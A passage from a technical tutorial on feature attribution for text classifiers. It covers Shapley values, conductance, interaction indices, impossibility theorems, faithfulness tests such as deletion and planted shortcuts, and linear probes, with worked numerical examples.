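Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging over every order in which the features can be added. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *d* features in the set *N*,

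$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. In our example there are two orders:

| Order | Effect of "good" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" first | 0 to 2: +2 | 2 to −1: −3 |
| "not" first | 0 to −1: −1 | 0 to 0: 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | −1.5 |

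In the linear classifier, both orders give +2 and −3. Deletion uses only the effect a feature has when it comes last, which is −1 for "good" and −3 for "not".

Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee introduced a common shortcut, Kernel SHAP, which switches off random groups of features, records the scores and fits a linear formula to them. The fit gives the most weight to combinations with very few or very many features present. The formula must also match the baseline's score and the full score exactly.

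With two features, we can do the fit by hand. The contributions must add up to −1 and come as close as possible to the scores for "good" alone (2) and "not" alone (0). The best fit is 0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not", which misses both scores by 1.5. When fitted over all combinations of features, Kernel SHAP gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, also fits a linear formula to altered inputs, but its weights generally lead to different contributions.

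Shapley values also depend on the baseline, which can change even their signs. With the filters' averages as the baseline, the "good" filter contributes −1.25 instead of +0.5, because the average review is already close to the hidden unit's threshold and more praise mostly lowers the score.

According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both use the same baseline, path and definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, it may only reflect those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They therefore include these choices in their checklist for researchers, along with the exact output explained and what counts as a feature.

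This explains why the numbers in our table differ, but it doesn't make them interchangeable. For example, only deletion gives the right answer for both filters if we want to know what removing a single one would do.

### Conductance and the hidden units

Hidden units can have contributions too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to measure how much of the score passes through a unit *y*. They call this its conductance:

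$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the network's output, the $x_i$ are its inputs, and both slopes are taken along the straight line from the baseline $\mathbf{x}^0$. If we treat the two filters as inputs, each filter's effect splits by hidden unit:

| | Through the first unit | Through the second unit | Total |
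|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −3 | −1 |

In the table, the row totals are the integrated gradients of the filters, and the column totals are the conductances of the hidden units. Conductance is complete for each layer. The filter for "good" has a total of zero because it contributes +2 directly and −2 through the unit that detects its combination with "not".

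Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to the filters of a text CNN, with word embeddings as the inputs. The baseline sets all embeddings to zero, and the filters don't have to rise in step as the embeddings grow. For example, suppose the slot activations add up to 2 for the "good" filter and 3 for the "not" filter, and the "not" filter has a bias of −2. The final values are still 2 and 1, but the "not" filter stays at zero for the first two thirds of the path. The conductances are then +0.8 and −1.8, compared with 0 and −1 when both filters rise in step. They would still be +2 and −3 in the linear classifier, where the path doesn't matter.

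Their network was a version of Kim's, trained on reviews. It had 64 filters for each n-gram length from three to six words. The 256 pooled features fed into ten hidden neurons and then the output. For 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from movie reviews, the researchers switched off the filters one at a time. They compared the resulting changes in the score with four measures of importance:

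| Measure | How to calculate it | Average correlation with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | the filter's value times the slope at the text | 0.99 |
| Conductance | the formula above | 0.88 |
| Activation | the filter's value | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | the average slope along the path | −0.43 |

Activation does badly because a ReLU's value is never negative, even when the filter lowers the score. Internal influence ignores how much the filter's value changed. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute its negative correlation to factors missing from the formula, including the embedding values, which were mostly negative. This is probably not the full explanation, because if the pooled features come from ReLUs, removing one can only lower its value, whatever the signs of the embeddings.

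The researchers call the 0.99 for gradient times activation partly artifactual, since switching off one filter is much like measuring a slope. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs and removing a filter doesn't switch any of them on or off, the network stays in the same linear region, and gradient times activation exactly equals the effect of ablation. In a network with 256 filters, removing one will rarely switch a neuron on or off. In our two-filter example, removing "good" does switch off the hidden unit, so the two measures give −4 and −1.

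Conductance did better in another of their tests. In an image network, they used each method to select the most important filters for each class, then trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. Average accuracy with five filters was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation; with 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%. The test measures how useful the filters are for recognising a class, not how much each one contributed to a single score.

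### What the filters contributed

Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated the conductances of all 256 filters for about 4,000 sentences from the same collection. Almost every filter pushed the score toward the same sentiment, positive or negative, in all the sentences where it had a noticeable effect. A hidden layer can reverse a filter's effect from one text to the next, as it does for "good" in our example, but this network seldom did so. A class identity would therefore describe most of its filters fairly well, even though they have no direct output weights.

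The score of a single sentence still combined many opposing effects. For each of the 100 sentences in the ablation test, the researchers added up the effects of the filters and divided the absolute value of the total by the sum of the effects' absolute values. This ratio would be 1 if all filters pushed the score in the same direction, but it was usually far below 1. (In our linear example, it is 1/5.) The network was also more redundant than the image network, where switching off an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the prediction.

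To look for negation, they found three filters with a high conductance for "not good" in the sentence "this is not good", then searched the 4,000 sentences for others in which these filters had a high conductance. Many contained a negation or a word that weakens a claim, such as "barely", but some were unrelated. The filters for "not bad" responded to negation more consistently.

The researchers conclude that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. The evidence for dedicated filters is stronger than the evidence for understanding. Each filter covers at least three words, so it can learn "not good" as a phrase, which a linear output layer could then use directly. The test doesn't show whether the ten hidden neurons combine a negation with a word outside the filter's range.

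### Shapley values for filters, mapped to phrases

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, calculate Shapley values for the filters of a text CNN. Their network, trained on 50,000 Amazon reviews of electronic products, had 50 filters each for one, two and three words. The method has four steps:

1. Run the review through the filters, and record each pooled feature and the n-gram that supplied it.
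2. Use Kernel SHAP to calculate the contribution of each of the 150 pooled features. For an absent feature, average the output over values that the feature takes in other reviews.
3. Assign each filter's contribution to its n-gram.
4. Add up the contributions of identical n-grams, then join overlapping n-grams into longer phrases and add up their contributions too.

In one review, several filters picked "extremely pleased", "am extremely pleased" or "extremely pleased with". The highest single contribution was 0.666, but the joined phrase "am extremely pleased with" received 3.749. Joining keeps the total unchanged and stops near-duplicates from crowding out other phrases. But it can run separate phrases together, as in "beautiful colors easy set up".

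Using filters as features keeps the number of features manageable. It also avoids giving a high contribution to a word that isn't in the review, which can happen with methods that switch words in the vocabulary on and off. Even so, 150 filters have $2^{150}$ combinations. Kernel SHAP usually samples twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,348 combinations here. Zhao and colleagues tested such sampling on a linear function of ten features and found that 100 of the 1,024 combinations gave a good approximation. Because the function was linear, the features had no interactions that could make sampling difficult.

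The text CNN was also an easy case, because its decision layers were a single linear layer with a sigmoid. The phrase "no problems" received 1.192 from one filter, more than any feature could add to a probability, so Zhao and colleagues must have explained the score before the sigmoid. For that score, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average, so there is no need to sample combinations of features. The same procedure would work with hidden layers, where sampling would be useful, but this experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be there.

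The third step also has a problem that better sampling can't fix. If a filter for complaints has an unusually low value, the lack of complaints raises the score, but the method assigns that increase to whatever harmless n-gram supplied the low value. This may be why "complained" counts 0.289 towards the positive class in one mixed review. To check, we would need the filter's weight and average value.

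### Scores for pairs of features

None of these methods shows that "good" and "not" interact. Shapley values, for example, simply split the interaction of −3 between the two filters. The Shapley interaction index reports it separately, averaging over all sets of other features that could be present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

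With only two features there is nothing to average, so the index is −3. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant whose parts always add up to the change in score. Here the parts are the 2, 0 and −3 we calculated earlier.

Integrated Hessians, from *Explaining Explanations*, does the same for path methods. The contribution that integrated gradients assigns to feature *i* depends on the values of all the features, so we can apply integrated gradients again to find how much feature *j* affected it. For two different features,

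$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i^0)(x_j - x_j^0)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(\mathbf{x}^0 + \alpha\beta(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^0)\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other rises. In a ReLU network, it is zero everywhere except at the borders between the network's linear regions, where it doesn't exist, so the formula would miss every interaction. Replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, solves this without retraining the network.

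As the smooth curve approaches the ReLU in our example, the interaction approaches (4/3) × ln(2/3), or about −0.54. It counts twice, once for each order of the two filters, and leaves +0.54 for "good" alone and −0.46 for "not" alone. The four parts add up to −1. The zero for "good" consists of +0.54 from the filter itself and −0.54 from its interaction with "not". The size of an interaction also depends on the method. The pair gets a total of −1.08 here, compared with −3 from the Shapley interaction index.

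Such scores can help explain why one classifier makes a mistake that another avoids. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted the positive class with 98.2% confidence, and a text CNN trained from scratch predicted the negative class with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT. In the CNN, most interactions were negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

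Both approaches are slow because there are so many pairs, but Shapley interactions are slower. Computing them for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each was estimated to take about 1,000 hours, even with sampling. Integrated Hessians was much faster at that size because graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives at once.

### What a complete attribution can't tell us

For any attribution method that is both complete and linear, a positive contribution is not a reliable sign that more of the feature would raise the score, although people often read it as one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. By linear, they mean that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete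 and linear.

A classifier with one feature shows why the inference fails. Compare these two scores at $p = 2$, with a baseline of zero:

$$s_1 = p, \qquad s_2 = 3p - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1)$$

Both scores are 2 at the text and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method must assign a contribution of +2 in both cases. But a small increase in *p* raises $s_1$ and lowers $s_2$. By linearity, the same problem arises in classifiers with many features, because adding separate functions of the other features leaves this contribution at +2.

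Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a test. Someone sees the contributions for one input and has to decide between two possible model behaviors, such as the score rising or falling as a feature increases. The theorem shows that no rule based only on complete and linear contributions can guarantee a better chance of being right than a coin toss for both behaviors.

The theorem makes two main assumptions:

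- The baseline must include values outside the range of changes we are asking about. If the baseline is an average over many texts, one text outside that range is enough.
- The possible models must be varied enough that the same behavior near the text can continue in many different ways farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition, but linear classifiers don't.

Our example shows two of the mistakes that the theorem describes. The Shapley value of "good" is +0.5, but increasing "good" slightly from 2 lowers the score by twice the increase. Integrated gradients gives "good" a contribution of 0, although the score is sensitive to it. The plain gradient, −2, gives the correct effect, but only for small changes.

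The contributions from a complete and linear attribution method have to account for the whole distance from the baseline, so they don't determine how the score behaves near the text. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that attribution methods must disagree, but it would apply even if everyone used the same complete and linear method.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on suitably changed inputs. This can take little compute for a text CNN. To find out how a filter affects a review's score, we can change the filter's pooled value in steps and rerun only the decision layers. This shows the effect of changing that value, but it doesn't show the effect of editing the text.

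The theorem's guarantee has to hold for every model in a large family, including very irregular ones, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors in experiments on eight data sets, but these were tables and images, not text. In the sentiment network of Dhamdhere and colleagues, most filters kept the same sign across thousands of sentences, so the sign of a contribution may be a better guide there than in the worst case. But the contributions for a single review can't reveal this regularity, which became visible only when many texts were compared.

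## Testing whether attributions match what the classifier does

When attribution methods disagree, as they did about "not good", the usual criterion for choosing between them is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. We can check a method against the exact contributions if the output layer is linear, but not if it has hidden layers, because then there are no exact contributions to compare with. Researchers have instead used the effect of deleting words, people's judgments, rules planted in the training data, and changes to a network's internal features.

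### Deleting the top-ranked words

A deletion test removes the words or features that an attribution method ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the prediction depended on them, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly.

The two-filter classifier with a hidden layer gives the "not good" review a score of −1, which corresponds to a negative-class probability of 0.73. Gradient times input attributes more of the negative score to "good" (−4) than to "not" (−3), while integrated gradients and Shapley values rank "not" first. Switching off "good" raises the score to 0 and lowers the negative probability to 0.50, while switching off "not" raises the score to 2 and lowers the probability to 0.12. Since "not" has the larger effect, gradient times input ranks the two words in the wrong order on this test.

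*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, introduced two measures that are now common. For a text *x*, a predicted class *k* and a set of selected words *r*,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(k \mid x) - P(k \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(k \mid x) - P(k \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is high when the prediction depends on the selected words, and sufficiency is low when those words alone are almost enough to produce it. In the example, "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.61 and a sufficiency of 0.23. The sufficiency is above zero because "not" has no effect on the score when "good" is absent.

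In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) ran an early deletion test on a text CNN. The network used 800 filters for two-word sequences to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 80% accuracy. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared length of the gradient with respect to its embedding. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero.

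In posts that the network had classified correctly, researchers first deleted the words with the highest scores for the true topic. Accuracy fell fastest with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), more slowly with sensitivity analysis and slowest with random deletion. In misclassified posts, they started with the lowest-scoring words. Accuracy rose with LRP, because its lowest scores went to words that counted against the true topic. Deletions based on sensitivity analysis had less effect than random ones.

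The result for misclassified posts was almost inevitable, because sensitivity analysis uses squared slopes, which are never negative. Its lowest scores therefore go to words that hardly matter, while LRP's go to words that count against the topic. The network also had a linear output layer, for which LRP gives nearly the exact contributions. The experiment shows that exact contributions are better than squared slopes for identifying decisive words, but it doesn't show how well LRP works with hidden layers.

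A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test if the text is repetitive. In the earlier max-pooling example, deleting a phrase that contributed +2 lowered the score by only 0.2.

### Unnatural text and other side effects

Another objection is that deleting words produces text unlike the training data, so the network's output may change because the input is strange, not because an important word is missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) discusses this problem and a common response, retraining the model on texts with the words removed. If the retrained model does much worse, the words were important.

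However, retraining tests a new model, so the result no longer applies to the one in use. The new model can also learn to rely on other features that carry the same information, which makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

Another response is to perturb the input less abruptly, although the perturbed inputs still don't correspond to real texts. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside the usual ones, and notes that the soft versions have proved more robust. It also divides each score by the score of a random explanation, so a value above 1 means better than chance. This helps because almost any deletion changes the output somewhat.

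Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, point out that in a text CNN, deleting a word also changes every n-gram that contains it. They therefore switched off whole filters instead. The table shows the accuracy on Yelp reviews after they removed the filters that each method ranked highest:

| Filters switched off | Chosen at random | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by LRP |
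|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 63.0% | 59.7% |

Both methods clearly found filters that mattered, and LRP did only slightly better than the gradient. Xiong and colleagues kept the gradient's sign, so the gradient method could distinguish support from opposition.

Their results were less consistent when they removed columns of the embeddings, meaning the numbers at the same positions in every word's vector. After they removed 150 columns chosen by LRP, the network classified only 2.1% of positive reviews correctly, compared with 92.7% after random removal. But it classified 95.7% of negative reviews correctly after LRP-guided removal and 92.4% after random removal. LRP may have picked the wrong columns for negative reviews, or the damaged network may have tended to predict the negative class whatever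 the review contained. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which is the problem critics of deletion had raised.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether contributions can predict which mistake a network will make. They took 415 financial complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts. When they switched off the 15 filters with the highest LRP scores for bank accounts, the network assigned 42 of the complaints to credit cards. When they chose the filters by the difference between their scores for bank accounts and credit cards, it assigned 367 to credit cards. This fits the earlier point that the difference between two class scores determines which of the two classes the network picks.

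Switching off filters avoids unnatural text but can still produce unnatural combinations of pooled features. This doesn't matter with a linear output layer, but with hidden layers the altered values may fall in a local linear region that no real text reaches.

### A contest on ten deletion measures

Deletion tests are still common. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to explain a classifier by reading a text and directly outputting an importance score for each token. They compared it with eight other methods on IMDb movie reviews and AG News articles, using an LSTM and a transformer as classifiers. They ranked the methods on each of ten measures, all of which involve removing parts of the input, and averaged the ranks.

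DeepFaith came first on the movie reviews, with an average rank of 2.3 for the LSTM and 2.1 for the transformer. The best competitors averaged 3.3 and 3.6. On the news articles, DeepFaith only tied with occlusion, the deletion method applied to single tokens. Both averaged 2.9 for the LSTM and 2.7 for the transformer.

Guo and colleagues tested their own method, DeepFaith, in a setup that favoured it in two ways. They trained DeepFaith on explanations from the other methods, after discarding those that scored poorly on the same ten measures used in the test. They also gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per text, whereas an earlier study of text CNNs gave LIME 5,000.

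The measures themselves disagree, as these results for the transformer on movie reviews show:

| Method | Probability left during deletion (lower is better) | Correlation for random groups (higher is better) | Average rank on all ten measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.308 | 3.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.210 | 0.301 | 4.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.052 | 5.5 |
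| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.128 | 5.6 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.040 | 6.8 |

The first measure deletes tokens from the most to the least important and averages the probability that remains. The second removes random groups of tokens and checks whether the sum of their importance scores predicts the change in the output. DeepFaith was the best of the nine methods on the first measure and the second worst on the second. An explanation can therefore put the tokens in a good order for deletion even if the sizes of its scores predict little about how the output changes. Averaging a method's ranks across measures hides this difference.

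### Asking people to use the explanations

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) measured how well explanations help people with three tasks. Their text CNN passed 150 pooled features through a hidden layer of 150 ReLU units, so they couldn't include the threshold method of Jacovi and colleagues, which requires a single linear output layer.

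They used Amazon product reviews, which workers on Mechanical Turk judged, and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics or physics, which graduates and postgraduate students judged. Each task used 100 texts per data set, half of them misclassified. The tasks were:

- **Find the better model.** People saw the same text with the top three fragments for each of two networks, one of them deliberately worse, and chose the more reasonable network.
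- **Guess the prediction.** People saw only the top three fragments and guessed the class that the network had predicted.
- **Correct an uncertain prediction.** People saw fragments for and against the predicted class, along with the probabilities, and guessed the true class.

A confident right answer scored 1 and an unsure one 0.5, with the same amounts below zero for wrong answers. The table shows the average scores, with product reviews first and abstracts second:

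| Method | Find the better model | Guess the prediction | Correct an uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random n-grams | 0.02, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.29 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| LRP, single words | 0.00, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.26 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05, −0.13 | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.10, −0.11 |

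Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed the last two methods themselves. Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each pooled feature by its gradient and keeps only gradients that favour the class. The other method trains decision trees to imitate the decision layers.

LIME was clearly the best at helping people guess the prediction. But fragments that look typical of a class to a person can score well on this task even if the network relied on something else. For example, the clothing classifier described earlier had a filter for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occurred in positive reviews. If such a phrase decided the prediction, a faithful explanation would show it, and people would probably guess wrong.

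Using explanations to pick the better model is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the explanations have to show that one network uses poor evidence. On product reviews, no explanation method did significantly better than random fragments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that when quality was similar, people preferred explanations with more highlighted text, a preference that has nothing to do with the network.

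Explanations did little to help people correct the model. When an uncertain prediction was wrong, every method's average score was between −0.25 and −0.55, so people mostly chose a wrong class too. These experiments date from 2019 and used one small architecture, but they show why whether people can use an explanation and whether it is faithful need separate tests.

### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far don't show which words the classifier used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a rule in the training data and checking that the classifier had learned it. Real classifiers also learn such rules without anyone planting them. The paper mentions sentiment models based on BERT that largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating like "3 out of 10".

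They inserted special tokens that didn't occur in the original texts and set the labels according to one of three rules:

- **Single token.** One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the class, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the class.

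The new examples made each training set 20% larger. For the rules with more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels. The classifier therefore couldn't treat every text with a special token as a planted example.

On new texts with the shortcut, classifiers trained with the planted examples were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The inserted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

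One measure is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. If the shortcut has two tokens and only one is in the top two, the score for that text is 0.5. The other measure is how far down the ranking we must go to find all the shortcut tokens.

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and 16 versions of three gradient-based methods on an LSTM and on BERT, using two sets of movie reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Some of the most popular versions did badly at finding even simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Performance also depended on details that researchers often treat as minor, such as the baseline and whether the method explained the class score or the probability.

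This is stronger evidence than a deletion test because the important tokens are known and the texts stay intact. The rules with several tokens also test interactions. In an ordered pair, neither token predicts the class alone, much as "not" has no effect without "good" in the two-filter classifier.

The test is still fairly narrow. Each shortcut decides the label completely, whereas evidence in a real review is often weak and spread over many phrases. The test also checks only whether a method ranks the right tokens first, so a method that exaggerates their contributions could still pass.

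### Comparing attributions with changes inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions for a linear classifier and one with a hidden layer. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converted the model's layer 7 activations into 32,768 features, and the classifiers took the values of these features at the last token of each sentence as input.

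| | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 32,768 | 116 |
| Hidden ReLU units | none | 32 |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 73.5% |

The 116 features are those that had a nonzero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of sentences. Since the two classifiers had such different inputs, their accuracies don't show whether the hidden layer was useful.

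Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated contributions with SHAP (software for Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient times input, using averages over 100 training sentences as the baseline. In the linear classifier, all three methods gave the weight times the distance from the average, as expected from their formulas. With the hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input.

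The figure of 0.62 probably reflects different baselines more than different methods. The SHAP program they used averages DeepLIFT contributions over the 100 sentences, while they computed integrated gradients with the average of the 100 sentences as a single baseline. As we saw, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients give the same result with one hidden layer if the baseline is the same.

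To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one SAE feature at a time and ran the rest of GPT-2. They recorded how the change affected the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations with these effects when they increased each of the 116 features at the last token:

| Classifier | Measure of importance | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
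|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Hidden layer | Length of the feature's weights to the hidden units | −0.011 | |

Only four of the eleven correlations, marked with an asterisk, remain significant after correction for the number of tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction. But they acknowledge that 20 features are too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably, and the averages over the ten draws were similar to the results for all 116 features.

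They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness. The conclusion is sound, but the weak correlations don't show that the methods explained the classifiers badly. The linear classifier's contributions are exact, so attribution errors can't explain its weak correlations. The contributions explain the added classifier, while the interventions measure the effect on GPT-2's own choice of the next word, and a feature that matters to one may hardly affect the other.

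Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. To test an attribution method instead, we would have to change a feature and record the score of the classifier that the method explains.

The correlations with direction are also hard to interpret because Xie and Al-Moubayed computed this table from each feature's average contribution over 2,000 sentences. In a linear classifier, these contributions measure distances from an average, so they nearly cancel out over many similar sentences. The remainder depends largely on which 100 sentences happened to form the baseline, and its sign is almost meaningless. The SHAP values for the hidden-layer classifier nearly cancel too, because swapping a sentence with a baseline sentence reverses the sign of every contribution.

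The weight doesn't have this problem, because increasing a feature by a fixed amount changes a linear score by the weight times that amount. This may be why the weight had the highest correlation in the table.

Contributions for single sentences also avoid the cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these contributions with the effect of switching off active features in 100 sentences. The average correlation with the direction of the effect was very weak, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the one with a hidden layer. The correlations with the size of the effect were 0.20 and 0.08, respectively.

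They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of each change. In one set of 100 pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. In the other, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence without sentiment words. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

This test measured how well the attributions identified the features that the edit had changed, using the AUC for ranking changed features above unchanged ones (0.5 is chance). SHAP values for the edited sentences reached an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

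Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out. The baseline may also be part of the cause. SAE features are zero about 87% of the time, so their averages are low. A feature that a deletion switches off therefore ends up close to its average and gets a small contribution.

The two edits also differ in position. The added clause is at the end of the sentence, where the classifiers read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Part of the gap between 0.792 and 0.520 may therefore come from how far the edit was from the last token. Testing this would require deletions and insertions at the same positions, preferably in more than one small model and one data set.

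## Linear probes: what a new linear readout can and cannot show

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network, like the one Xie and Al-Moubayed added to GPT-2. It computes a new score, whereas attribution methods divide up a score the network already computes. The probe's accuracy shows how well a linear layer could do the task at that point in the network.

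Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the procedure for image classifiers:

1. Freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and save the activations $\mathbf{h}_k$ of layer *k*.
2. Train a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_k + \mathbf{b})$, to predict the labels from these activations.
3. Measure its error on new inputs.
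4. Do the same for other layers and compare the errors.

Training a linear probe doesn't change the network. The training problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training is also fast once the activations are on disk. For one image network, Alain and Bengio could train on about 6,000 saved examples per second, compared with 100 when they had to run the network each time.

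In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 77% after the eighth of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. A later layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one. The error falls because a linear classifier can use only information in a suitable form, and the layers gradually put it into that form.

The two-filter classifier with a hidden layer does the same on a small scale. Its hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g + p_n - 2)$:

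| Filters switched on | Pooled features | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" and "not" | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| Only "good" | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Only "not" | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A probe on the hidden units can reproduce the score exactly, as the first unit minus three times the second. The hidden layer makes the information it keeps easier to use, but it also makes the last two rows identical, so the probe can't detect whether a review without "good" contains "not".

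A low probe error doesn't prove that training produced the useful features. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even before training, with random weights. A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network.

### Probing the pooled features

In a text CNN with hidden layers, a probe is most informative when it reads the pooled features, just before the decision layers, because it then uses exactly the same filters as the full classifier. If the probe is just as accurate as the full classifier, the hidden layers add little on that data. If it is clearly worse, the features probably interact.

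Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison on Yelp reviews. They trained a CNN with a linear output layer and found it as accurate as one with a hidden layer. A probe tests more strictly what the hidden layer adds, because a network trained without that layer can learn different filters to make up for it.

We can fit a probe to the two-filter example by hand. Let *g* and *n* be 1 when "good" and "not" are on and 0 when they are off, and count the four combinations equally. The probe's weight for "good" is its average effect: +2 without "not" and −1 with it, which gives 0.5. The effects of "not" are 0 and −3, which gives −1.5. The fit must also have the right average score, 0.25, so its constant is 0.75:

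$$\hat{s} = 0.75 + 0.5g - 1.5n$$

| Filters switched on | Network's score | Probe's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" and "not" | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Only "good" | 2 | 1.25 | +0.75 |
| Only "not" | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The best linear fit misses all four scores by 0.75, a quarter of the interaction's size. This is true of any interaction between two on/off features. The exact score is $2g - 3gn$, and we can rewrite the product as

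$$gn = \left(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}g + \tfrac{1}{2}n - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

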